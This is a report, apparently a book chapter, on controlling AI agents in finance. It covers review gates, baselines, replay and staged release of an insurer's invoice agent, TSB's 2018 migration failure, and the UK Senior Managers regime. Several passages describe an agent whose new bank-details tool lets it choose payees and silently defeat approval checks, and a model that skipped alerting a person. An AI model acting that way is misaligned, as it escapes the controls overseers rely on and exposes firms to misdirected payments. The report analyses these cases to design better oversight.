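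### What the savings rest on

The table gives the main results. An intervention is an occasion when a person had to steer, clarify or correct the work, and a cycle is one round of work by the agent or a person.

| | Pricing program | Negotiation program | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Average estimated saving in effort | 38% | 76% | 53% |
| Average interventions per request | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
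| Average cycles per request | 6.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Median cycles per request | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The median request needed two interventions, so a few difficult ones raised the average. The negotiation program had the larger saving and the higher average number of cycles, which suggests that repeated attempts require little human effort when the agent does most of the repeated work.

Developers estimated how much effort AIOS had saved on each request, and their team leaders checked the estimates. Nobody built the same features without AIOS for comparison. People often misjudge how long work they didn't do would have taken, and the developers and team leaders were judging their employer's product. Daya and colleagues accept that their results are descriptive and do not prove that AIOS caused the savings. They did not measure the code's quality or how easy it will be to maintain.

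The study provides even less evidence about the gates. The averages imply about 142 interventions, but an intervention is not the same as a rejection at a gate, and the paper includes no count of errors that reviewers caught or missed. Every request ran under the same controls, so the study has no comparison group without gates. Daya and colleagues conclude that the savings did not come from bypassing controls. That may well be true, but the table could look the same if reviewers had approved everything without reading it.

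Zafin could test the gates with fairly little effort. Someone outside the team could plant known faults in a sample of plans and finished code, then count how many the reviewers send back. That number would be more useful than the 53% to a bank deciding whether to copy the design.

Reviewers can also hold finished code in a test system for days and reject it without harming anyone. A finished payment, however, has already left the bank, so the last gate in a payment workflow has to come after the agent prepares the instruction and before the bank receives it.

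### Recording what the firm approved

Zafin's gates check each piece of work, but the workflow that produces it can also change. Some agents on AIOS choose their own model, within a policy. An agent can also write up a finished job, and later agents can consult the write-up once an operator has reviewed it. A firm therefore has to review changes to the workflow as well as its output, whether those changes come from retraining, a supplier's update, a new set-up or the model's randomness.

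American banks can't take a review procedure directly from their regulators' latest guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026. The OCC, which supervises national banks, says the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly.

A sensible procedure starts with an approved baseline, a dated record of the exact workflow that someone authorised. The table shows what the insurer from the earlier examples might record for its invoice agent.

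| Part | What the baseline records | How the insurer detects a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, release and settings | Inspect the requests actually sent, and rerun a few fixed cases every day |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction | Compare file fingerprints |
| Tools | Each tool, its version and what it can read or change | Compare the tools the agent receives with the approved list |
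| Permissions | What the bank and the supplier file allow the agent to do | Read the permissions from those systems every night |
| Data | Stored notes, approval thresholds and reference files | Compare fingerprints, and log every edit to files that change daily |

The settings should come from the requests sent to the model, because a log can be wrong. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks at IBM. The logs listed the randomness setting for Anthropic's models as zero, but the software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at their default. A reviewer who trusted the log would have approved a zero-randomness baseline that was never run.

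### Deciding who must approve a change

The insurer can sort changes by how much damage they could do and how easily it could undo them. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training page for software teams, uses the same two tests. It treats any edit to a workflow's own files as high risk by default, since a small edit can have large consequences. For the insurer, the sorting might work like this:

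- A change may proceed automatically if it can't affect which invoices the agent pays or where the money goes, such as a new layout for the monthly report.
- A reviewer must test a change that could alter decisions but gives the agent no new powers, such as a reworded prompt.
- The finance director must give fresh approval for a new model, a different arrangement of agents, a higher limit, or a tool that can change records. The same applies to a decision to keep fewer records, since Han would renew authorisation when the retained evidence changes too.

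If the supplier releases a new model every few weeks, the director's approval may become a formality. The director could approve in advance any release that changes no decisions in testing, as long as this approval never covers new powers.

Ordinary software should do the sorting, based on the differences it detects. In Microsoft's example, an agent writes a plan and rates its risk, and that rating determines whether a person must approve the plan. That seems unwise when the plan would expand what the agent can do. The software should also compare the workflow with the last approved baseline, not yesterday's version. Otherwise a designer could make ten small changes that each qualify to proceed, and nobody would review their combined effect.

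### Replaying past cases

To replay a case, a tester runs an old invoice through the changed workflow and compares the result with the original outcome. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. The answers may be worded differently, as long as the new version doesn't break a rule that the old one followed.

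*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay with recorded responses from replay against live systems. With recorded responses, the new version of the invoice agent receives the same delivery note as the old one, listing thirty-eight chairs. Against live systems, the missing two chairs may have arrived since, in which case paying the full £8,000 would be correct. Recorded responses are better for testing a change, but the new version may request information that the old one never looked up. Khatchadourian notes that the tester needs a rule for such requests. The safest rule is probably to stop the replay and show the case to a reviewer.

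Comparing only the final decisions can hide important differences between runs. In Khatchadourian's data, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Some of these differences are harmless, such as two independent lookups in reverse order. But in a case with a negative trade price, the model quarantined the record all three times and called the tool for alerting a person only once.

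The number of repetitions also affects the result. Khatchadourian gives the example of an agent that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. The chance that every run agrees is:

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% for three runs

0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ ≈ 43% for eight runs

If the insurer ran the old version three times on each invoice and the new version eight times, the new one would look less consistent even if nothing had changed.

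Average accuracy can be just as misleading. When Han refreshed a conventional credit model with more data, a standard measure of how well it ranked borrowers fell only from 0.7901 to 0.7899. Yet 23 of the 1,937 test applicants received a different decision, and all of them had originally scored within 0.0161 of a cut-off. The insurer should therefore read every case where the decision changed, and include extra invoices close to its own thresholds, such as those just under £10,000.

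### Parallel running, a small release and a way back

Old invoices may not resemble next month's, so parallel running tests the new version of the agent on incoming ones. The current version keeps paying invoices while the new one processes copies of them but can't pay, send emails or edit records. A reviewer compares the two sets of proposed payments each day. This can't test everything, because the new version's actions have no effect. If it tries to email a supplier to ask for a credit note, the supplier never receives the email, so the reviewer doesn't learn how the agent would have handled the reply.

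The insurer can then let the new version pay a small share of real invoices. At 2%, that would be four of its 200 invoices a day, or about £32,000 of the daily £1.6 million. It should choose them at random, because starting with the easiest invoices would make the new version look better than it is. It should also decide beforehand which results would justify a larger share and which would end the trial. Zillow raised its offers before it had the results of earlier ones. The insurer can avoid a similar mistake by waiting for at least one month-end, when suppliers' statements reveal wrong payments. It will need more invoices if the error is rare.

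Microsoft suggests a similar progression for software agents. At first, an agent only proposes changes. It then completes low-risk ones, and later installs software on a test system. It still needs a person's approval before it changes the live system.

Knight Capital's engineers made the firm's losses worse by rolling back to a version that contained the fault. The insurer should practise rolling back before the release, then compare the whole restored workflow, not only the model, with the baseline. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the insurer may have to use a fixed script or have clerks process invoices by hand, so it needs to keep enough clerks who know how.

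### A new tool for editing bank details

Suppose the designer gives the invoice agent the tool mentioned earlier, which corrects suppliers' addresses so that staff don't have to, but can also change the suppliers' bank account details. The nightly comparison detects the new tool and permission, and the change goes to the finance director for fresh approval. With this tool, the agent could both create a payment and choose the account it goes to, which would defeat the purpose of the maker-checker rule.

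Before the director decides, the designer gives the reviewer the reason for the change, the exact differences from the baseline, a list of every field the tool can edit, all the test results (including failures), and instructions for undoing the change. The reason covers only addresses, so the reviewer should ask why the tool can edit account numbers. A tool limited to addresses would solve the staff's problem with much less risk, and many firms could end the review there.

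Suppose the insurer still wants help with bank details, since suppliers sometimes change banks. The reviewer then has to check some things herself rather than rely on the designer's account. She reads the agent's permissions in the supplier system and tries to change an account number in a test copy. She also chooses some of the test cases and follows the designer's instructions to restore the old version.

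She also has to check whether the new tool weakens any existing control. The insurer requires approval for payments to a new bank account. If the software decides whether an account is new by looking it up in the supplier file, it will treat any account the agent has entered there as familiar, and the new-account trigger will no longer work even though nobody has changed it. A payment of £7,600 is also below the £10,000 threshold that would require approval. The designer can fix the new-account trigger by making it compare the account with the last one a person confirmed, stored where the agent can't change it.

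Replaying old invoices helps less here, because the records can't include responses from a tool that didn't exist yet. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) partly solves this by replaying the recorded part of a case, such as the model's request to pay a substituted account, while running the new version of the tool live. The reviewer can then see whether the tool blocks the request. This live test belongs in a test copy, where it can't send money.

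Chawla and Koul tried the method on six small incidents, including a substituted account and an invoice in the wrong currency. The tests failed the unsafe tools and passed the repaired ones in all six. When the researchers replaced every step with its recorded response, the tests failed the repaired tools too, because the new code never ran. They then made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools. The method flagged 51, and none of the others let the recorded unsafe action through. But the method could not have detected 110 of the alterations from these recordings, because each recording covered only one input. The researchers also simulated the models, and wrote the incidents and the tests together.

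One blocked account therefore isn't enough evidence. The reviewer should also test the agent with a forged email giving new bank details, a genuine invoice with a different account number at the bottom, a real change of bank, and a request that changes only an address. The agent should be able to propose a new account but never to complete the change.

During parallel running, clerks keep updating bank details while the agent's proposals go only to the reviewer. In the small release, the agent sends proposals for a few suppliers to a clerk, who phones each supplier to confirm the change, using the number already on file, not the one in the email. Clerks should keep making these calls after the full release, because a convincing forgery could fool the agent even if it did well in the tests. The insurer can also hold the first payment to a changed account for a day or two.

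Removing the tool wouldn't reverse the edits it had already made, so the insurer also needs a saved copy of the supplier file, a list of the agent's edits, and a way to hold any pending payment to an edited account.

### Evidence for reconstructing an action

Suppose a supplier complains six months later that £7,600 never arrived. The insurer needs to find out who changed the account, what evidence they had, who confirmed the change and what the clerk saw when approving the payment. Han separates explaining an action from reproducing it. To explain it, the insurer needs the inputs, the tools' responses and the rules that applied, all of which it can store itself. Reproducing it also requires the old model and its settings, which often belong to the model's vendor.

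Han expresses the value of the retained explanation as:

E = ω × φ

Here ω is the share of the important steps that the firm recorded, and φ is how faithfully the records reflect what caused the action. Both range from 0 to 1. If the insurer recorded 95% of the steps but the agent's stated reasons had nothing to do with its decision, φ would be zero and so would E. Storing more of the agent's explanations wouldn't help. The insurer should keep the email that requested the change and the exact response from the supplier file, so that an auditor can check the agent's reasons against them.

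To make a decision reproducible, Han recommends keeping the model itself where possible, along with its settings, the data its tools returned, what each agent passed to the next and the thresholds in force at the time. In the credit experiment, the preserved old model returned the original score of 0.5580 and refused the loan again. Han then ran three separate tests, each changing one fact about the applicant. Each change turned the refusal into a referral, as the stated reasons had implied.

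An insurer that rents its model may be unable to keep a copy. Han proposes running a model locally or giving the agent less authority. For the bank details, less authority is probably enough. If a clerk has to confirm every new account, the insurer can answer the supplier's complaint from the email, the edit and the note of the phone call, even if nobody can run the model again. Daya and colleagues write that AIOS can replay a run from its recorded state. This would help an auditor follow what happened, but it doesn't show that the model would make the same choice again.

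The records must also distinguish a decision from a failure to decide. In Khatchadourian's data tasks, if the software couldn't find a valid answer in the model's output, it recorded "quarantine", one of the three permitted decisions. Nobody could later tell those entries from quarantine decisions the model had actually made. The insurer should record these cases as failures and send the invoices to a clerk.

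Detailed records create a privacy risk because they copy prompts and data that may include personal information. Chawla and Koul's software removes secrets before it stores anything. But the account number is in dispute in the supplier's complaint, so the insurer has to keep it where few people can read it and neither the agent nor its designer can edit it.

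## TSB, 2018 to 2023: a named executive fined for a failed system change

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its business to a new computer platform, which began to fail immediately. Many customers could not use their accounts, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The PRA fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, as well as the bank. After the errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup's London desk, regulators penalised only the firms.

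The PRA fined Abarca over how he had relied on a supplier. The new platform was conventional software, but the case is relevant to AI because most financial firms that use AI depend on a supplier for the model.

### A move that TSB could not reverse

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer systems, which it could have done until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly to save money by moving it to Sabadell's platform, Proteo. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would build, test and run a British version. SABIS relied on 85 other companies, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

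TSB first planned to move in November 2017, a date it later acknowledged was "deliberately ambitious" and chosen with very little information. In September 2017 it decided to draw up a new plan, and nine days later, before the plan was finished, it publicly promised to move early in 2018. The new plan soon fell behind as well. Tests that should have followed one another ran at the same time, and the last ended the day before the board met to approve the move.

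The platform had two data centres that ran together, so one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both at once under heavy use. A few weeks before the move, it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The PRA found that TSB's IT department made this decision informally, kept no record of it and did not report it to anyone more senior, because it saw no risk. The FCA concluded that the full test would probably have revealed a configuration fault that later made internet and mobile banking at times unavailable.

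Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, TSB copied its customers' data successfully, but the website and app then failed. Customers overloaded the phone lines, so many went to branches, where the systems were also slow. All 550 branches had problems. TSB could not go back to Lloyds' platform, and a kill switch would have been little use, since switching off the new platform would have left customers with no bank. In its emergency rehearsals, TSB had assumed that it would fix any problem within a few days, and its written plans covered only the first 48 hours.

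The PRA put the number of affected customers at 1.9 million. By April 2019 TSB had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress, or about £145 per complaint, though some complaints probably led to no payment. In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, according to the Bank of England. The fines totalled £48.65 million after a 30% discount for settling.

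### What Abarca did not ask

Before he joined TSB in October 2015, Abarca ran SABIS's Spanish company and was Sabadell's chief process and information officer. At TSB he was accountable for the system change and for the relationship with SABIS. His background should have helped him ask SABIS good questions. It may also have made him more inclined to trust the answers, although the PRA made no finding on that.

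The PRA's 2023 notice to Abarca sets out what happened in the last two weeks:

- On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm that they were ready.
- On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable" about the tests still to come. Three of the four suppliers had replied.
- On 10 April the fourth supplier replied. On the same day the board approved giving Lloyds notice, which committed TSB to the new platform.
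- On 17 April the remaining tests finished. Abarca signed a statement for the board that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."
- On 18 April the board considered a 972-page memo recommending the move. The memo included Abarca's statement but not the letter from SABIS.

The PRA described the letter and the suppliers' confirmations as, to some extent, statements of "good intention or expectation" rather than completed work. All but one mentioned outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca knew this but did not ask SABIS for an updated letter or further formal confirmation from the suppliers.

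The PRA found three failings. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job, even after problems with the services that had already moved, including cash machines and the mobile app. He did not get enough evidence that SABIS and its critical suppliers had finished preparing, or that SABIS was supervising those suppliers properly. He did not adequately consider whether to investigate further before relying on SABIS's letter. The Bank of England's summary links the third failing to the assurance he gave the board.

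These findings do not include the decision to test only one data centre, although Abarca's own department made it. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017.

It is also uncertain whether a second letter would have prevented the failure, because by 17 April SABIS could truthfully have written that the remaining tests were complete. Abarca would have learned more by asking what SABIS had tested and under what conditions. The final test report, which arrived that afternoon, noted that the test of digital banking had not covered both data centres together.

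### How the PRA set the fine

The PRA uses five steps to set a fine. It first takes away any profit from the breach, which here was zero. It then takes a percentage of the person's income in the last full tax year before the breach ended, depending on how serious the breach was. For Abarca it chose 15%, citing his seniority, the length of the disruption and the number of customers affected. The next two steps allow changes for aggravating or mitigating factors and for deterrence. The PRA noted Abarca's cooperation and clean record but made no adjustment. Finally, it took off 30% because he settled early:

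£777,356.86 × 0.15 ≈ £116,600

£116,600 × 0.70 = £81,620

Abarca's fine was about 10.5% of his annual income, or 38 days' pay. TSB's fines were almost 600 times as large. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's findings.

### How the regime assigns responsibility

The PRA acted under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to UK banks since March 2016. The regime replaced a system that had not satisfied those who examined the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) divides the regime into three parts, covering senior managers, other staff whose mistakes could cause significant harm, and standards of conduct for almost everyone. The firm itself must certify the second group each year. The table shows the most important elements for a senior manager.

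| Element | What it does | In Abarca's case |
|---|---|---|
| Approved role | A regulator must approve a person before they take a senior role | He held SMF18, a role for the most senior person in charge of an area who has no other senior management role |
| Statement of responsibilities | Lists what that person answers for | TSB's technology, its continuity plans, and the design and management of the move |
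| Responsibilities map | Shows how the firm divides duties among its senior managers | He was accountable for building and carrying out the migration programme |
| Conduct rules | Set standards for the person's own behaviour | The PRA fined him under the second rule for senior managers |
| Duty of responsibility | Lets a regulator act against a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule in their area | The PRA did not use it |

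The second conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulatory requirements. In this case, the requirements were the PRA's outsourcing rules, which apply even when the supplier belongs to the same group. Abarca shared responsibility for these rules with another senior manager, but he was the one responsible for the relationship with SABIS.

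The duty of responsibility works in a similar way, but it is a separate provision in the Financial Services and Markets Act. A regulator that uses it must prove four things:

- The person was a senior manager at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The breach concerned an activity for which that person was responsible.
- The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop it.

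Parliament passed a law that would have made senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. It replaced that law in 2016, before any regulator had used it, so the regulator now has to prove that they did not. The regulator also has to prove any breach of the conduct rules.

The PRA judged that Abarca's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses for a CIO in his position", which implies that several choices could have been acceptable. He would probably have met the standard if he had examined the test results, sent an expert to question SABIS and made SABIS fix any problems the expert found, even if a hidden fault had then caused the same disruption. The PRA also expects more care when the risk is higher, and TSB's move was large, complex and irreversible.

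Other financial centres have comparable regimes. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since 2024 and insurers and pension funds since 2025, and requires firms to defer part of each named person's bonus. Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required firms to name a "manager-in-charge" of each core function, including information technology. The Singapore central bank's guidelines on individual accountability took effect in 2021 and rely more on expected outcomes than on detailed rules. None of the three has copied the full British regime, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*.

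### Why naming a person might prevent losses

Making one named person responsible for work split between teams can close gaps between them. In February 2018 TSB changed who confirmed the tests of the platform's speed and capacity. The heads of the business departments still signed off the requirements, but the IT department now confirmed which of them had been tested. The FCA found no evidence that anyone had explicitly told the board about the change. If one executive had been responsible for both the sign-off and the confirmation, a department head could not have assumed that IT had checked something while IT assumed that the department had accepted the risk.

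A named person can also have clear authority to stop a system. Knight Capital had no procedure giving anyone that authority over its router. At TSB, Abarca helped stop the move planned for November 2017. In April 2018 the board, one of its committees and a team of executives each approved part of the process, which made it less obvious who should call off the move. But the board relied on Abarca's statement about SABIS, so it would probably have delayed the move if he had refused to sign it.

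The third argument is that people ask for better evidence when they will have to defend a decision personally. The fine alone seems too small to have this effect. Suppose an executive sees a 1 in 20 chance that a serious failure in their area will lead to a fine like Abarca's. The expected cost is:

£81,620 × 0.05 ≈ £4,100

That is about two days of Abarca's pay. Most executives probably care more about possible damage to their careers, years under investigation and being named in a public notice. But these incentives were already in place at TSB when Abarca signed, as he had been a senior manager under the regime for more than two years. Similarly, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that the law required.

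### Evidence that the regime works

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) surveyed firms for its own 2020 evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, and a large majority thought the regime had improved behaviour. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that it is widely seen as a success in improving accountability, governance and culture. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) found broad support for simplifying the regime without losing its benefits.

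These are opinions, mostly from people with a stake in the answer. A bank has little reason to tell its regulator that its rules don't work, and law firms earn money by advising on those rules. But the banks' answers are still some evidence, because banks bear most of the cost and could have complained more.

Enforcement has been rarer than early supporters expected. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported that on 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people under the regime. The law firm predicted more fines within two years. But according to Mondaq, by 2026 no regulator had brought a case under the duty of responsibility, and the regime had not noticeably increased the number of individuals facing enforcement action.

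A small number of cases could mean that senior managers had become more careful, or that regulators find it too hard to prove what one person should have done in a large organisation. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether serious failures became less common or less costly. A simple comparison before and after 2016 would be weak because banks' technology changed so much in those years. Most other financial firms joined the regime later, so comparing them with banks would be better in principle, but asset managers and high-street banks tend to have different kinds of failure.

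A firm could collect more direct evidence itself by counting how often a named executive delayed a release, asked for another test or refused to sign, and recording what the extra checks found. If the executive had approved fifty releases in a row without asking for further checks, the signature would probably not be preventing many losses.

The evidence that the regime clarifies who is responsible is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents losses. TSB is one case in which a named executive failed to prevent a loss, and executives who did prevent losses are unlikely to appear in an enforcement notice.

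### Objections to holding one person accountable

The PRA did not expect Abarca to find the faulty configuration himself. He did not write the software, and TSB could not give orders directly to SABIS's 85 subcontractors, but he could have asked for further evidence, reassessed SABIS or told the board that he wasn't yet satisfied. Critics argue that the named person may not control the system. This objection is much stronger when a firm names someone who can't see the test results or delay a release. Such a person has no reasonable steps to take, so the firm should change the job or choose someone else.

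The named person may also become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, by putting the blame on a person who had little control over the technology. Elish wrote mainly about operators of automated systems, such as pilots. The British regime partly addresses this problem by naming senior executives instead. At Knight, it would have directed attention to whoever was responsible for the release procedure, not to the technician who missed a server.

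Still, senior people can also take more than their share of the blame. The FCA found that TSB's board had not sufficiently challenged the timetable or the reasons for the delays, and those failings were not Abarca's alone. The regulators fined the bank much more than they fined him, and did not treat the failure as one man's fault. A firm can reduce the risk of unfair blame by recording who made each important decision and what they knew, which protects an executive who raised concerns and exposes one who didn't.

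The third objection is that executives will respond by producing paperwork. TSB's consultants had already written more than 40 reports on the migration, and the department heads' statements of readiness were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph. The regime also costs firms £434.5 million a year, according to an FCA estimate cited in Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

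Defenders can reply that much of this cost has little to do with senior managers. In October 2026 the regulators proposed changes that would cut it by about 53%. The largest saving they quantified, £133 million a year, would come from abolishing certification of other staff, which now covers around 139,000 people. Firms would still have to keep senior managers' statements of responsibilities up to date, but would no longer have to send each revision to the regulators.

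Some other proposals could weaken accountability. The FCA would let firms fill certain senior roles by notifying it instead of waiting for approval. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026) notes that the duty of responsibility would still apply to managers appointed this way, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could be appointed.

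The regulators would also remove SMF18, the role Abarca held, because they think firms have overused it as a catch-all, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). That article says the removal would apply only to firms that the FCA alone regulates, while A&O Shearman describes it as affecting banks too. Firms that lose the role would have to give its responsibilities to another senior manager. This would leave fewer named managers, and they may know less about the systems they answer for. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the changes need Parliament to pass a bill.

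Finally, personal liability may discourage executives from using helpful technology. An executive who approves a new system may have to answer for its failure, but is less likely to be investigated for keeping an old one that is slow and expensive. The main reply is that the law requires reasonable steps and doesn't punish every bad outcome. Keeping an old system isn't necessarily safer either, since TSB would have had to leave Lloyds' platform by 2024 anyway. TSB's managers also pursued an ambitious timetable despite the regime, so fear of liability doesn't always make executives too cautious. The objection may well be right for some firms, but it is hard to test because there is little evidence of the systems executives chose not to buy.

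### Relying on a supplier for AI

UK regulators apply the same regime when a firm uses AI. An executive who must approve a supplier's new model is in a similar position to Abarca, because the supplier did much of the testing and has more information. In some ways the executive's position is harder. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and had detailed contracts with it, whereas the developer of a large AI model may have thousands of customers and little reason to show any of them its test results. TSB also had to decide only once, while an AI supplier may release several new versions a year.

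Other parts of the case apply less well to AI agents. An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so even a supplier that reports its tests honestly and completely may be unable to promise how the agent will handle a particular payment.

The insurer's finance director would face this problem if the invoice agent's supplier wrote that a new version was "ready for use in finance". Like much of SABIS's letter, that statement is an expectation. The director should ask which version the supplier tested, when, on how many invoices and with which tools, and how many wrong payments the agent proposed. The insurer can then test the same version on its own invoices and bank connections, as TSB should have tested both of its data centres. If the supplier won't answer, the director can still reduce the amount that the agent may pay without approval, or decline to use it for payments.

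## How United Kingdom regulators apply personal accountability to AI

British financial regulators rely on the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for accountability over AI and have no separate accountability rules for it. The regime requires named executives to take reasonable steps to control their areas, and the PRA fined TSB's Carlos Abarca under it. The FCA does not plan to add regulations for AI and argues that firms need flexibility because the technology changes quickly.

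The regime has no senior role specifically for AI. Each senior manager answers for the AI in their own area, so a bank's head of lending answers for a model that helps decide loan applications. This is sensible, because a single head of AI would have little control over the bank's lending policy or the number of staff who check applications. But one automated workflow can cross several managers' areas, and nobody may be responsible for the connections between those areas.

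### A loan decision that crosses four departments

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to help decide personal loans. The agent reads each applicant's payslip and works out their annual income. A statistical model then scores the application, and the bank lends successful applicants up to a quarter of their income. Clerks handle any payslip the agent can't read.

One night the agent's supplier updates the underlying model, and the agent starts treating one-off bonuses as regular monthly pay. An applicant who normally earns £2,000 a month, but received a £600 bonus in the most recent month, now appears to earn £31,200 a year instead of £24,000. Her borrowing limit rises from £6,000 to £7,800.

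| Senior manager | Responsible for | What they see after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | Lending policy and limits | The limit is still a quarter of income |
| Head of operations | The clerks who handle unclear payslips | Slightly fewer payslips to handle |
| Head of technology | The supplier's contract and keeping the system running | No outages |
| Head of risk | Independent testing of the scoring model | Normal results, because the tests take the income figure as given |

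All four could be doing their jobs as written, yet nobody has to compare the agent's income figures with real payslips after an update. If 50 applicants a month borrow the extra £1,800, the bank lends £90,000 a month more than its policy allows. The bank may not find out until some of those borrowers miss payments.

The bank could close the gap by making the head of lending accountable for the whole workflow, including the steps other departments run. The head of technology would still manage the supplier, but would have to tell the head of lending about each update. A reviewer can test this arrangement by asking all four managers separately who could stop the agent from approving loans tonight. If they give different names, the bank has the same kind of gap that TSB had when its business and IT departments split the sign-off of tests.

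### The Treasury Committee's request for guidance

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee pressed the regulators to be more specific, in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee thought the regulators were doing too little to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and criticised their "wait and see" approach. The committee asked the FCA to explain, before the end of 2026, what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well senior managers must understand the AI in their areas. It also wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests of market shocks caused by automated systems.

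The question had become more urgent because banks were about to let agents deal with the public. A month earlier, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) had reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA to prepare trials with retail customers. Until then, banks had mostly used such technology in the back office.

Legal experts also called on the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings, according to *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted that managers had only generic guidance and enforcement decisions that mostly predated AI. It thought past cases about moving IT systems gave part of the answer, since they required boards and managers to think carefully before introducing new technology.

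In March 2026 the FCA agreed to publish examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). This was less than the committee had asked for, because examples are not binding.

### The regime at five levels of autonomy

Meanwhile the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He received 140 written submissions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles a person can have alongside AI and assesses how well the senior managers' rules work in each. The table applies the five roles to the bank's loans.

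| Person's role | In the bank's lending | Mills's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk uses AI to summarise a payslip | Works well |
| Collaborator | A clerk and the AI assess the application together | Works well |
| Consultant | The AI recommends a loan and the clerk decides | Works well, but the clerk may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | The AI prepares the loan and the clerk authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
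| Observer | The AI lends within set limits and a manager monitors the results | Accountability is clear but harder to exercise, and the firm may struggle to show meaningful human control |

No firm told Mills that this model of accountability should change, and he agreed that it still applies. But he is concerned that, at the last two levels, an AI model's opacity and its drift over time could leave nobody in real control of a decision. The regulator could still identify the head of lending from the bank's records, but to fine her, it would have to prove which reasonable step she had missed. That is hard if nobody can explain why the agent approved a particular loan.

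The fourth level may already be more troublesome than Mills suggests. The three people who approved Citigroup's mistaken Revlon payment were approvers in his sense, and the bank knew who they were, but their approval gave it very little control over the payment. A bank could therefore have weak human control well before it lets an agent lend on its own.

Mills also argues that personal accountability matters when firms race to adopt AI, because some may treat fines as an acceptable cost of growth, and an executive who is personally liable has more reason to object. He adds that the strain on the regime could ease if future models are less opaque, or if better testing tools help managers check a supplier's model before and after they start using it. Neither development would help an executive who has to approve a system now. Respondents told him that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could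 make firms more confident about adopting autonomous AI.

The Mills Review does not bind the FCA. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay the same, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published its examples, which include 20 brief case studies, on 19 October 2026. The examples cover the treatment of consumers, governance, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). They create no new requirements, and the FCA will update them as the technology develops.

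In some of the poor practice, firms started using AI tools before deciding how to govern them, National Law Review reported. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and controls added afterwards left gaps in accountability. One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Such a panel might have asked who would check the loan agent after an update. It would not have caught the update itself, so the bank would still need someone to monitor the agent in use.

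The FCA warned firms against relying too much on human reviewers to prevent bad outcomes. If reviewers keep having to correct an AI system, the firm should consider changing the system or how it uses it (Mondaq, 2026). Suppose the bank's clerks correct one income figure in ten. Adding clerks would catch more of the errors, but it would probably be better to stop the agent from reading the kinds of payslip it gets wrong.

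A third group of examples concerned suppliers. Some firms accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, much as Abarca relied on a letter about TSB's platform. Another firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the model was retired. By contrast, one firm designed its service to work with more than one provider.

Mondaq advises firms to map where they use AI, including AI inside services they buy. For agents, the most practical form of this map is a register with one entry per agent. The entry for the loan agent would list its purpose, its supplier and current model, what it can read and change, who checks it day to day, the senior manager accountable for it and the person who can switch it off. Any missing detail would be easy to spot. The register also has to include agents that staff set up for themselves, which a central list is most likely to miss.

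### Reasonable steps after October 2026

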